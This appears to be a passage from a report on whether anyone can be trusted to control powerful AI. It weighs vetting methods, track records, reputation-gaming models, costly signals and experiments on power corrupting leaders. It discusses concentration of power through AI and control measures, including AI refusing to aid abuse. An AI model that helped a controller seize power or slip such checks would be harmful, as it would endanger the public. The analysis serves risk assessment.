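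An elected government has a much better right than a chief executive to decide what happens to everyone. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". But a right to decide is not evidence of how officials would behave once they had the AI, and a government that already has an army and a police force could do more damage with it than a company could. If a company has a 5% chance of abusing the power and a government has a 3% chance, the government is the better choice but still fails a 1% threshold.

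A government should have to prove more when it wants to use powerful AI than when it wants to stop others from building it. If it wrongly stops a company, people lose the benefits of that company's AI until the ban ends, but wrongly giving a president exclusive control of the AI could destroy everything the ban was meant to protect. To run the system itself, a government should have to show that its courts and legislature could still take it away, even after the AI had replaced many of the people who would enforce their orders.

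People who say that nobody qualifies also need to show that the power can be withheld from everyone, since their position is only useful if it can. Yudkowsky and Soares want a globally coordinated halt, and they say governments will need experts on chips, data centres and foreign compliance to arrange one. The inspectors enforcing it would also hold power, but much less. If abuse of an inspector's powers would do four times as much harm as good use would do good, the formula puts the highest acceptable chance of abuse at 20%, a standard that ordinary vetting and supervision might well meet. Carlsmith, who supports a halt in principle, worries that some versions would concentrate power. The more the enforcers could do with their authority besides stopping AI projects, the closer their threshold would be to the one for the controllers they replaced.

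## How well vetting detects untrustworthy people

Vetting means examining people before giving them access or office, by interview, record search, test or reference. It may well be enough for the inspectors enforcing a halt, but reducing a would-be controller's risk from a starting 10% to a 1% threshold requires a likelihood ratio of 11. This means the process would have to catch at least ten in every eleven untrustworthy people, and more if it also rejected some trustworthy ones. Governments have vetted people who handle nuclear weapons and state secrets for decades, so their experience is a good place to look for a process that accurate.

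### The polygraph and rare offenders

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of US scientists calculated what would happen if the government tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies:

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Others who fail | Spies who pass | Others who pass |
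| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Avoids false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, 1,606 people fail and only 8 of them, about 0.5%, are spies. The test correctly clears 84% of loyal employees, but they outnumber spies 999 to 1, so the 16% it wrongly fails far outnumber the spies it catches. The second setting produces only 39 false alarms but misses 8 of the 10 spies. It gives the right answer for 99.5% of employees, but calling everyone loyal without a test would be right for 99.9%.

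A pass is weak evidence of loyalty at either setting. At the first setting, 84% of loyal employees and 20% of spies pass, so a loyal employee is 4.2 times as likely to pass as a spy. At the second setting, a loyal employee is about 1.2 times as likely to pass.

Real polygraphs are probably less accurate than the committee assumed. It used an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the median in laboratory studies was 0.86. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which the participants had little to lose. A spy has more to lose and may have been trained to beat the test. The committee called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak". The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500,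 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

Untrustworthy people are probably much more common among would-be controllers than among these employees. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidates are untrustworthy. The first setting would then fail 80 of those 100 and about 144 of the other 900, so 36% of the people who failed would be untrustworthy. False alarms also matter less here, because a company can turn down many good candidates and still fill one job. But 20 of the 776 people who passed, or 2.6%, would be untrustworthy, which is above a 1% threshold. The main problem shifts from false accusations to untrustworthy people who pass as they go from very rare to fairly common.

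Polygraph examiners ask about things people have already done, so a candidate who would abuse power only after getting it can answer truthfully without revealing the risk.

The committee thought testing might still deter some offenders and prompt others to confess, because people believe it works. It also warned that this belief could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

### Nuclear weapons duty

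The US military screens people who work with its nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* (2017) covers people with specified duties involving the weapons, their command systems or the nuclear material. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), a site for people with security clearances, these people have a personal interview and must be dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient. They also need emotional stability, integrity, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". A certifying official considers any bad conduct in the context of the whole person, and can later withdraw certification, for example if someone starts drinking heavily.

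We couldn't judge the programme's accuracy by counting the people it removes. A high number could mean that officials are good at spotting unreliable people or that they remove many reliable ones, and nobody can count the unreliable people they miss.

The criteria also suit a different purpose, since they favour people who will follow lawful orders and handle weapons safely. O'Neill's question, "To do what?", therefore applies to vetting too. The public needs some AI engineers who would refuse an order from their own chief executive or from a president, and a process that looks for allegiance and a positive attitude might even screen them out.

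The military supplements screening with a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If 1 in 1,000 certified people would misuse a weapon, the chance that two people chosen independently both would is one in a million. Better interviews couldn't plausibly reduce the risk that much. The protection is much weaker if one person chooses the other or can persuade them to go along, and a chief executive can usually do both.

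Presidents go through none of this, although they alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Constitution sets requirements for age, citizenship and residence, and leaves the rest to the voters. The reliability programme also depends on superiors certifying their subordinates, and the president has no superior. Any officials who certified a president would be the president's own subordinates. If they could disqualify a president, they could overturn an election, and the president's enemies would have a strong reason to try to control the process. So there is a good reason not to screen presidents this way, but it means that screening covers the people who maintain the weapons and not the person with the most power over them.

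### Clearances and the insiders who had them

Security clearances are the most extensive vetting that large numbers of people go through. According to *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), a top-secret clearance involves interviews with current and former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, as well as a review of medical and psychiatric records and sometimes a polygraph.

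Some people who passed vetting for a clearance have done great damage. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, gave counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state and avoided detection for decades. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba, knew the identities of American covert agents. Chelsea Manning was an army intelligence analyst, and Edward Snowden and Harold Martin were contractors.

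These cases show that a clearance does not guarantee that someone is trustworthy, but to calculate an error rate, we would also need to know how many spies vetting rejected, how many it deterred from applying, and how many are still spying undetected. A short list of known cases could mean that clearances work well, that few people want to betray secrets, or that the authorities rarely catch people who betray them.

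The cases also have different causes. Snowden and Manning gave secrets to journalists or published them, and many people think they were right to do so. An investigation designed to find foreign agents could easily miss someone who acts on conscience. It could just as easily miss a chief executive who wants power for himself, since he could want that without being in foreign pay or deep in debt.

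Governments now do more checking after they grant access. Pistillo and colleagues describe continuous vetting of people with clearances and monitoring of what users do on classified networks. These measures are closer to the checks discussed earlier than to a judgement of character, and they can catch people who were loyal when interviewed but changed afterwards.

### Integrity tests

Employers have tried to measure honesty more cheaply with integrity tests, questionnaires about a person's attitudes to things like theft and sometimes about past misconduct. Psychologists judge these tests by their validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later behavior. A validity of 0 means the test predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

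*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 correlations between integrity test scores and job performance or bad behaviour, covering 576,460 data points. It estimated a validity of .41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance, and found that the tests also predicted bad behaviour such as theft and absenteeism. A report on the same research, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, noted that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone, which suggests they may be less useful for predicting one rare and specific kind of abuse.

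Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) got a less favourable result in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. Integrity tests predicted bad behaviour at work with a validity of .42 when people reported their own behaviour, but only .15 when the researchers used employee records and .11 when other people reported it.

Each side objected to the other's choice of studies. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran complained in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that Van Iddekinge and colleagues' new analysis used only part of the available data and included scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 meta-analysis met their criteria.

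The gap between .42 for self-reports and .15 for records matters more here than who was right about the database. Someone willing to admit to stealing on a test will probably also admit it in a survey, so self-reports may make the tests look better than they are. Records make the tests look worse because they leave out everyone who got away with it. Those people are the most like a dangerous controller, and studies can't easily identify them. There is also a general reason to lean towards the lower figures. According to Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, Sackett and colleagues found in 2021 that earlier research had substantially overestimated the validity of many ways of selecting employees.

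Validities can be turned into rough likelihood ratios. Suppose that 10% of candidates are untrustworthy, and that test scores and the tendency to misbehave both follow bell curves. The ratio for a pass then depends on how many people the employer lets through:

| Validity | Ratio if the better-scoring half pass | Ratio if only the best tenth pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .15 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| .42 | 2.5 | 7.7 |

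So even with the most favourable figure for misconduct and 90% of candidates rejected, a pass falls short of 11. With the figure from employee records, a pass is only slightly stronger evidence than a kept promise. These validities also come mostly from ordinary employees and applicants, who had no superintelligent adviser to help them answer the questions.

### Measuring malevolence

Vetting can also look directly for harmful personality traits. Psychologists call narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends) the "Dark Triad". *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those with more of these traits behaved worse at work.

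Existing ways of choosing leaders don't seem to keep out people with psychopathic tendencies. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined studies of these tendencies and leadership, and found that people who had them were slightly more likely to become leaders. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they wrote that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a true psychopath, but that selection does not screen out psychopathic tendencies at all, at least among men. Women with the same tendencies are penalized for them.

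A slight link between psychopathy and leadership gives little support to the guess, made in the debate over Herd's argument, that future leaders of AI projects have five times the usual odds of psychopathy. But most leaders in such studies run ordinary organisations, and the link could be stronger where leaders have more to gain. Even a slight link means that holding a senior job is no evidence against psychopathy, so a board would be mistaken to think "he would never have got this far if he were like that".

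Althaus and Baumann, who add sadism to the list, think the most dangerous people are the hardest to identify. Psychologists have learned about psychopathy largely from prisoners, who tend to be impulsive. Someone equally callous but patient and charming has no reason to see a therapist and will probably never go to prison. Such a person can also lie in the questionnaires and interviews that psychologists usually use to measure these traits.

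Althaus and Baumann proposed developing measures that are hard to fake. One option is to ask former colleagues and friends, though a manipulative person may have fooled or bribed them. Another is to measure the brain's response to pictures of people in pain, and look for pleasure or a lack of distress. Researchers would need known examples to calibrate such a scan, but these are mostly diagnosed psychopaths, who differ from the ones the scan is meant to catch. They also considered tests that measure a trait through performance on a task without revealing the task's purpose, but the few they found seemed to have low validity.

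They wanted these measures to work like a security clearance for people in very influential positions. They also suggested using them on people whose feedback trains advanced AI, since those people could affect its behaviour as much as an executive does. They warned that a government could brand its opponents as psychopaths, and that any real test would wrongly condemn some people and miss others.

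The proposal got a lot of attention from people who work on catastrophic risks. According to *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours rates the problem as potentially one of the highest priorities. But six years later, it seems a clever candidate could still fake their way through any existing test. Even a perfect test would identify only people who were already malevolent, not those whom power would change.

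### What AI companies do

AI companies vet staff, mainly to keep out spies and thieves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation for which Anthropic said it used strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put a former FBI agent in charge of corporate security, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where its superintelligence team works. None of the companies has published how many applicants it rejects or how often its vetting decisions turn out to be wrong, so outsiders can't calculate how strongly passing indicates that someone is trustworthy.

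Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities have tried to get jobs there and that it expects more to try. Vetting should be good at catching false identities. Almost no honest applicant uses one, so discovering one is very strong evidence against the person. Anthropic also warned that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join, which no hiring check can detect.

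In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had joined the company in 2025. According to a court filing cited in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors later alleged that he was affiliated with the Saudi government and had photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

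If the allegations are true, hiring checks either missed a hostile agent or passed someone who became one later. OpenAI found the device itself and said its recent actions showed its security programme working. That is fair, but it supports monitoring people rather than judging them in advance. Five people familiar with the company told reporters that staff had raised concerns about security for years, partly because anyone with access to the code could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. The more people who can see something valuable, the more likely it is that vetting has missed at least one untrustworthy person among them. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of being an undetected spy, the chance that there is at least one is about 63%. Restricting access lowers that chance, but restricting it to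 only the leaders creates one of the conditions that make a coup easier.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes matching the scrutiny of each employee to their access. Most employees would need only a check against official lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would answer questions about their travel, business ties and contacts abroad. The few who could copy a model or disable its safeguards would go through something like a government clearance, with continuous vetting afterwards. It argues against excluding foreigners as a group, since about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Nationality would be a poor test because, as with the polygraph, nearly everyone it flagged would be loyal.

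California law makes vetting harder. An employer who commissions an investigative report on someone must explain its nature and scope in writing, get the person's permission, and let the person ask for a copy. One expert told the Senate that these rules could stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a spy shouldn't get to read the assessment. The government could hold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), partnerships with willing companies may include "assisting with personnel vetting." But a government that advises on who may work with the best models could also use that role to keep out people who would resist its orders.

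### Who vets the people in charge

The principle of matching scrutiny to access, taken literally, puts chief executives in the strictest group, because they can tell others to copy a model or remove its safeguards. But the measures companies have described are aimed at the people below them. In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House dates for hiring outside auditors, setting standards for technical controls and holding board reviews. The list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) does not include vetting leaders.

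Some executives have probably been investigated for a security clearance, since US companies that do classified work usually need clearances for their most senior managers. These investigations mainly check whether they would betray the government, not whether they would mislead their board or try to gain power over the government. Founders often never applied for their jobs. A board could hire investigators to examine a chief executive, but the result would matter only if the board were able and willing to act on it.

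Vetting in government is similar. Nominees for senior posts usually go through an FBI background check, but elected leaders need no clearance. Althaus and Baumann point out that most elected or appointed positions require no personality test. Unlike most executives, politicians face years of hostile investigation by opponents and the press. This often uncovers past misconduct, and surviving it is probably better evidence of trustworthiness than passing a friendly interview. However, a politician's supporters need very strong evidence to change their minds, so a damaging discovery may not affect who gets the job.

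### Which results would be strong enough

As with a record of promises, vetting can provide strong evidence against someone much more easily than in their favour. When set to avoid false alarms, the polygraph in the committee's example fails 20% of spies and only 0.4% of loyal employees, so a spy is about 51 times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. In a group where 1 in 1,000 is a spy, someone who fails is still 95% likely to be loyal. In a group of candidates where 10% are untrustworthy, someone who fails is about 85% likely to be untrustworthy. If the test really were that accurate, failing it would be a good reason to reject a would-be controller, even though the test is useless for accusing ordinary employees.

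Documented facts can identify untrustworthy candidates better than a polygraph. A false identity, a concealed payment from a foreign government or proof of past fraud is rare among trustworthy candidates and much more common among untrustworthy ones. Finding one should normally be enough to refuse a candidate control of powerful AI. A search that turns up nothing is only weak evidence of trustworthiness, because most untrustworthy people have nothing like this in their past or have hidden it well.

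No single pass described here reaches a ratio of 11. Two passes with a ratio of 4.2 each would have a combined ratio of about 18 if they were independent. The National Research Council's committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine different kinds of test, but found no serious research on whether doing so works. Combining tests would help least in the most important cases, because someone who can charm an interviewer can probably charm the referees too.

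Ordinary staff can meet the 1% threshold more easily than a chief executive can. An engineer from a group in which 1% are untrustworthy meets it before any vetting, and a pass with a likelihood ratio of 4.2 would cut the risk to about 0.24%. If copying a model also requires a second person's approval, the remaining risk could be very small. For a chief executive with a 10% starting risk, the same pass leaves a risk of 2.6%, and a chief executive usually doesn't need a second person's approval.

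## Whether past conduct predicts conduct with far more power

Even a fairly good vetting process would leave most would-be chief executives of an AI company with more than a 1% risk of abusing their power. Their track records are better evidence than an interview and might supply what is missing, since many have run organisations for years and had chances to cheat. But those records come entirely from a time when the candidates had much less power, and there are good reasons to expect some people to behave differently once they have more.

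### How much a clean record can show

Suppose a leader has had n opportunities to abuse a position and has taken none of them. If the chance of abuse on each occasion is p, and the occasions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, and it is roughly 3/n:

| Opportunities without abuse | 95% upper bound on the rate of abuse |
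| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A bound of 1% therefore requires about 300 opportunities. A leader who had one a month would need 25 years, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. The bound applies to each opportunity separately, so the risk over a career would be higher.

The opportunities have to be comparable too, meaning that the person would have gained about as much from abuse and faced about as little risk of punishment. If a treasurer has passed up 300 chances to steal $100, none of them counts as a chance to steal $1 billion. By that standard, nobody has had an opportunity comparable to controlling powerful AI, so n is zero and the formula gives no bound. Predicting a controller's conduct from a record therefore requires a theory of how conduct changes with the stakes.

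Likelihood ratios require less, because a kept promise can be some evidence even when the stakes were small. At the ratio of about 1.19 from the earlier example, fourteen kept promises would give a combined ratio of about 11, enough to reduce a 10% risk to 1%. This assumes that an untrustworthy leader who has kept thirteen promises is no more likely than other untrustworthy leaders to keep the next one.

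That assumption is usually false. Suppose the 80% of untrustworthy leaders who kept the promise in that example did so because investors would otherwise have left. The same incentive would make them keep all fourteen. If trustworthy leaders never broke a promise, the ratio for the whole record would be 1/0.8, or 1.25, the same as for a single promise. If trustworthy leaders instead had an independent 95% chance of keeping each promise, only 49% of them would keep all fourteen. A spotless record would then be more common among untrustworthy leaders, so it would count slightly against a leader.

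The variety of promises a leader has kept matters more than the number. A leader might have kept one promise to investors, another to a junior employee who could not have complained, and a third to a rival who would never have known if it were broken. Those three, kept for unrelated reasons, could easily be better evidence than thirty kept to please the same investors.

### Behaving well until it pays not to

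The prospect of gaining power can itself be a reason to behave well. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone deciding whether to trust a partner with uncertain motives. The partner can show reliability only through actions, and so benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or providing useful services. In some situations, the partner then has an incentive to "cash in" on that reputation.

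Here is a two-stage version. A chief executive could gain $10 million today by hiding a bad safety test. If the board found out, it would dismiss them. If they keep the job, they have a 10% chance of one day controlling powerful AI, and an untrustworthy executive would value that at $100 billion. Dismissal would therefore cost such an executive 10% of $100 billion, or $10 billion. In general, an untrustworthy executive will behave well in the first stage if

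s < d × k × V

where s is the gain from cheating now, d the chance of getting caught, k the chance of reaching the second stage, and V the value of abusing power there. With these numbers, a 0.1% chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating a bad bet. In the second stage nobody can dismiss the executive, who takes the $100 billion.

If every untrustworthy executive reasons like this, an honest report in the first stage has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it carries no information. If half of them imitate honest executives, the ratio is at most 2. For the ratio to reach 11, no more than about 9% could do so.

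V depends on what the executive believed at the time. Someone who ran a company twenty years ago, and expected AI to stay an ordinary business, had no reason to behave well then for the sake of ruling a country later. Their conduct then may therefore be better evidence of their character than anything they have done since they began to expect powerful AI, although they may have changed in the meantime.

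Conduct is also informative when the leader saw almost no chance that it would be discovered. Private messages that a court later releases are therefore much better evidence than public statements. But outsiders can't obtain such messages on demand, and leaders who expect lawsuits will learn to write their messages with a judge in mind.

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson worked out how long this kind of imitation lasts. In their game, a monopoly chain store faces a series of rivals who each decide whether to enter its market. Fighting a rival with a price war costs an ordinary store money, so on any single occasion it would rather give way. But the rivals think there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. If it ever gives way, they will know that it doesn't, and every later rival will enter. An ordinary store therefore fights early rivals so that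 later ones will think it may enjoy fighting.

The store that enjoys fighting corresponds to a trustworthy controller, who keeps promises by preference, and the ordinary store to an imitator. Suppose the rivals start with a 10% belief that the store enjoys fighting, and will enter if they think it is more likely than not to give way. Kreps and Wilson's formulas then give these results:

| Rivals left, including this one | Chance that an ordinary store fights | Likelihood ratio of a fight |
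| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 78% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 33% | 3 |
| 2 (if it fought the one before) | 33% | 3 |
| 1 | 0% | unlimited |

With five or more rivals left, the rivals learn nothing from a fight, no matter how many came before. With three left, a fight raises their belief from 10% to 25%, and another with two left raises it to 50%. Even if the rivals start with a belief of only 1 in 1,000, they stay out while more than ten of them remain.

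The table probably overstates how much past conduct would reveal in the case of AI. Every round of the game has the same stakes, so an ordinary store has less to protect as the end approaches, and its behavior starts to reveal that it is ordinary. With AI, the largest prize comes last, so an imitator would have no reason to stop pretending before then, and outsiders might never see the rounds that would expose the pretense. Outsiders also don't know how many rounds are left, while the leader of an AI company may have a fairly good idea.

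A long record rules out some dangerous people. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a store that cares too little about the future gives way to the first rival. Similarly, reckless or impatient leaders tend to get caught early, so a decade of good conduct makes it unlikely that a leader is reckless or impatient. Those who remain are either honest or dangerous but patient.

Good public conduct also doesn't refute what insiders say in private. Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with observing that all the rivals could know the store is an ordinary one and still stay out, as long as each was unsure what the others knew. The store would keep fighting to deter anyone who might still be fooled. A chief executive considered dishonest by all their closest colleagues could likewise keep promises to everyone else.

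Scholars of international relations have the same problem with rising powers. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a weak state has to cooperate with stronger ones whatever it wants, so its cooperation is a poor guide to what it will do when it is strong. In the early 2000s, China had not yet made a significant attempt to revise the international order. American observers could conclude little from this, so the United States hedged. Even a China with hostile aims would have cooperated to avoid containment while its economy grew.

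Yoder adds that the declining side most needs to learn the other side's intentions early, while it can still respond. Citizens and governments are in this position with AI companies. If they wait for a company's conduct to become informative, they may learn its intentions too late to act on them.

The same reasoning makes misconduct more informative than usual. An untrustworthy leader with $10 billion to lose has a strong reason to behave well, so one who cheats anyway is probably impulsive or thought nobody would find out, and either would be a bad sign. Honest leaders also make mistakes, so a critic has to rule out a mistake before treating an act as misconduct.

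### Acts that an untrustworthy leader would avoid

A leader who wants to prove their good intentions has to do something that an impostor wouldn't. Yoder points out that such a signal need not be expensive for an honest sender, as long as it is expensive for a dishonest one. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI:

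| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only on breaking a commitment | Publicly promising to test models |
| Sunk | At once, whatever happens later | Building test facilities |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing to verify AI systems |
| Reducible | At once, but later conduct can offset it | Investing in models that people can interpret |

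Anthropic decided early on to hold back its Claude model until another company had released a similar one. CSET counted that decision as a signal with installment costs. Anthropic did give something up by waiting, but that is evidence of good intentions only if a company with bad intentions would not have done the same.

There is a strong argument that showing restraint would have been worthwhile. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. In the paper's model, a rival that expects American aggression will start a preventive war, which would cost each side c. An aggressive America would gain V from dominating the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. America can first incur a sunk cost m to show restraint, and if this convinces the rival, the rival does not attack.

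A restrained America will accept the cost m as long as it is less than c, the cost of war. An aggressive America will accept it as long as m is less than c + V, because it avoids the war and later gets the prize, worth V. If c is 10 and V is 100, the restrained country will accept a cost of up to 10 and the aggressive one up to 110. No value of m deters the aggressive country without also deterring the restrained one. The same holds for installment costs. The model is about states, but it also fits a company that fears a government will shut it down. A company that wants to seize power gains more from avoiding a shutdown than an honest one does, so it is willing to spend more on looking safe.

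Tying hands works differently, because the sender faces a penalty only if it breaks the commitment. Patell and Guest find that the penalty must be at least V to stop an aggressive state. Both kinds of state then behave well, so the rival is safe but still doesn't know which kind it is facing. A penalty that large acts as a check, so good conduct under it isn't evidence of character.

A penalty also deters only if someone can impose it. A state that dominates the world has little to fear from other countries' disapproval, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Shareholders may also forgive a chief executive who breaks a promise to be careful if the company makes money. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, such as assets held in escrow that a country would forfeit if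 it broke its word. But AI might make the economy grow so much that a sum that looks enormous today would later seem trivial.

Suppose, in the two-stage example, that looking trustworthy raises an executive's chance of controlling powerful AI from 10% to 15%. To an untrustworthy executive who values that control at $100 billion, the increase is worth $5 billion. They would give up a salary, donate their shares or pay for a large safety team to get it, so generosity with money is weak evidence that an executive can be trusted.

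Suppose the act also cuts the chance that a later abuse would succeed, from certainty to g. The untrustworthy executive's expected gain changes from 10% × V to 15% × g × V, which is lower whenever g is below two-thirds. An honest executive loses nothing from a lower g, because they don't plan to abuse the power. So the acts that best distinguish the two are those that would make a later abuse fail. The executive could give an outside body the power to remove them, end their own exclusive access to the newest model, or campaign for a law that would bind their own company and be hard to repeal.

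Giving up power is the clearest way for someone to show that they aren't seeking it. George Washington commanded a victorious army in 1783 and resigned his commission. If he had wanted to rule the country, he would have been giving up his chance to do so. Few people in AI have done anything comparable, partly because few have yet had much power to give up.

The act has to be hard to undo. Otherwise, an untrustworthy executive can perform it now and reverse it later, which leaves g close to 1. Patell and Guest call the strongest version a foreclosure guarantee, an act after which abuse would be difficult or impossible. One example would be building only AI systems that refuse to help with abuse. They note that nobody knows how to make such refusals fully reliable, that outsiders would need to be sure there was no secret second system, and that the guarantee would have to carry over to every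 successor the system helped to build.

A leader's failure to send a convincing signal of good intentions is much weaker evidence of bad intentions than the signal would be of good ones. Yoder notes that the usual ways for a state to show it is peaceful, such as reducing its army, leave it vulnerable to third parties, so even peaceful states hesitate. An honest AI executive might similarly refuse to give up control for fear that a worse company would win the race. An untrustworthy executive would give the same reason, so outsiders have to ask for acts that don't weaken the company against its rivals. For example, the company could give an outside body the power to dismiss the chief executive, which wouldn't slow down research.

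### Whether power changes people

Everything so far assumes that leaders are either trustworthy or not, and stay that way. But a country's leadership can change, and so can its leaders' aims, especially when they are close to dominance. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They show that even a fully convincing signal of trustworthiness reassures a rival only if the chance of a later change for the worse is below the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If those harms are 10 and 100, the chance must be below 10%.

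For a single controller, let t be the chance that a trustworthy person starts abusing power after gaining it. More evidence about the controller's past can't bring the total risk below t, because someone who passes every test may still abuse power later.

Psychologists and economists have tried to measure how power changes behaviour. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran two real-money experiments at a Swiss business school. In the first, they randomly chose 162 of 478 students as leaders, who decided how to split money with their followers. A selfish split gained the leader 50 points, while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders also had a more extreme option, which gained them 150 points while the followers lost 180.

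The estimated chance that a leader would choose a selfish split was 39% with one follower and no extreme option. It was 61% with three followers, 59% with the extreme option, and 78% with both.

The second experiment bears more directly on whether past conduct predicts later conduct. Before it began, the students said what a responsible leader should choose, and only about 3% named the selfish split. The researchers told everyone this result. Then 168 leaders made five decisions in each of three stages. All started with one follower, but 72 got two more followers in the second stage and the extreme option in the third. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish split beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low never chose a selfish split in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

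Since the researchers assigned power at random, the two groups should have been similar initially. If we assume that everyone who behaved well with more power would also have done so with less, about 59% of the students who would have kept a clean record with little power misbehaved when they got more. For these students, good conduct with little power was a poor guide to conduct with more.

A personality test that the students took weeks earlier was also a poor predictor of how power would affect them. Those who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but gaining power corrupted them as much as the others. The effect of power was larger in leaders with more testosterone.

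These results can be explained without a change of character. The extreme option tripled what a leader could gain, so some leaders may have been willing to act selfishly only for the larger sum. The researchers also kept the followers' total loss the same, so a selfish split took 20 points from each of three followers, compared with 60 from a single follower. Taking a little from several people may feel less bad than taking a lot from one. Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting what a controller will do, because powerful AI would offer its controller far more to gain and many abuses would spread the harm over millions of people.

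In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) used the same design with 445 students, 177 of them leaders. Leaders with the extra option again behaved more selfishly. Having more followers made leaders' reasoning about moral dilemmas less principled, but the evidence that this then made them more selfish was only suggestive. These results partly support the original finding. The best-supported part, that leaders with the extra option behaved more selfishly, is also the easiest to explain without corruption, because those leaders had more to take.

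Other studies have found different effects. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment for *Does power corrupt or enable?* They measured participants' moral identity, roughly how important being moral is to their view of themselves. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more in their own interest, while those with a strong one acted less so, apparently because feeling powerful made them more aware of the moral side of a decision.

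If that is right, power mostly amplifies the traits people already have, and careful selection could work. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty gave no protection, but the two teams studied different traits and different kinds of power. DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of having power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over other people's money. Giurge and colleagues warn that many experiments on power ask participants to remember a time when they had it or to play a manager, and that participants may then act as they think powerful people should.

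In Science Trends' *Powerful People And Moral Decisions*, another group of researchers summarise their own work on moral dilemmas. They found that powerful people draw more on opposing styles of moral thinking, but usually reach the same decisions as everyone else. The dilemmas tested moral judgement, which can differ from conduct. Most of the students in the Swiss experiment judged correctly what a responsible leader should do, but acted differently when money was at stake.

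A 2008 study by Handgraaf and colleagues, described by Giurge and colleagues, may be the most relevant to AI. People with more power over a partner behaved more selfishly, but this effect shrank when the partner was completely powerless, perhaps because some people feel responsible for those who can't defend themselves at all. This slightly supports Herd's claim that secure power brings out the best in people. But the followers in the Swiss experiments were also completely powerless, and nobody could punish the leaders, whose choices were anonymous. Most leaders with the most power still took the money.

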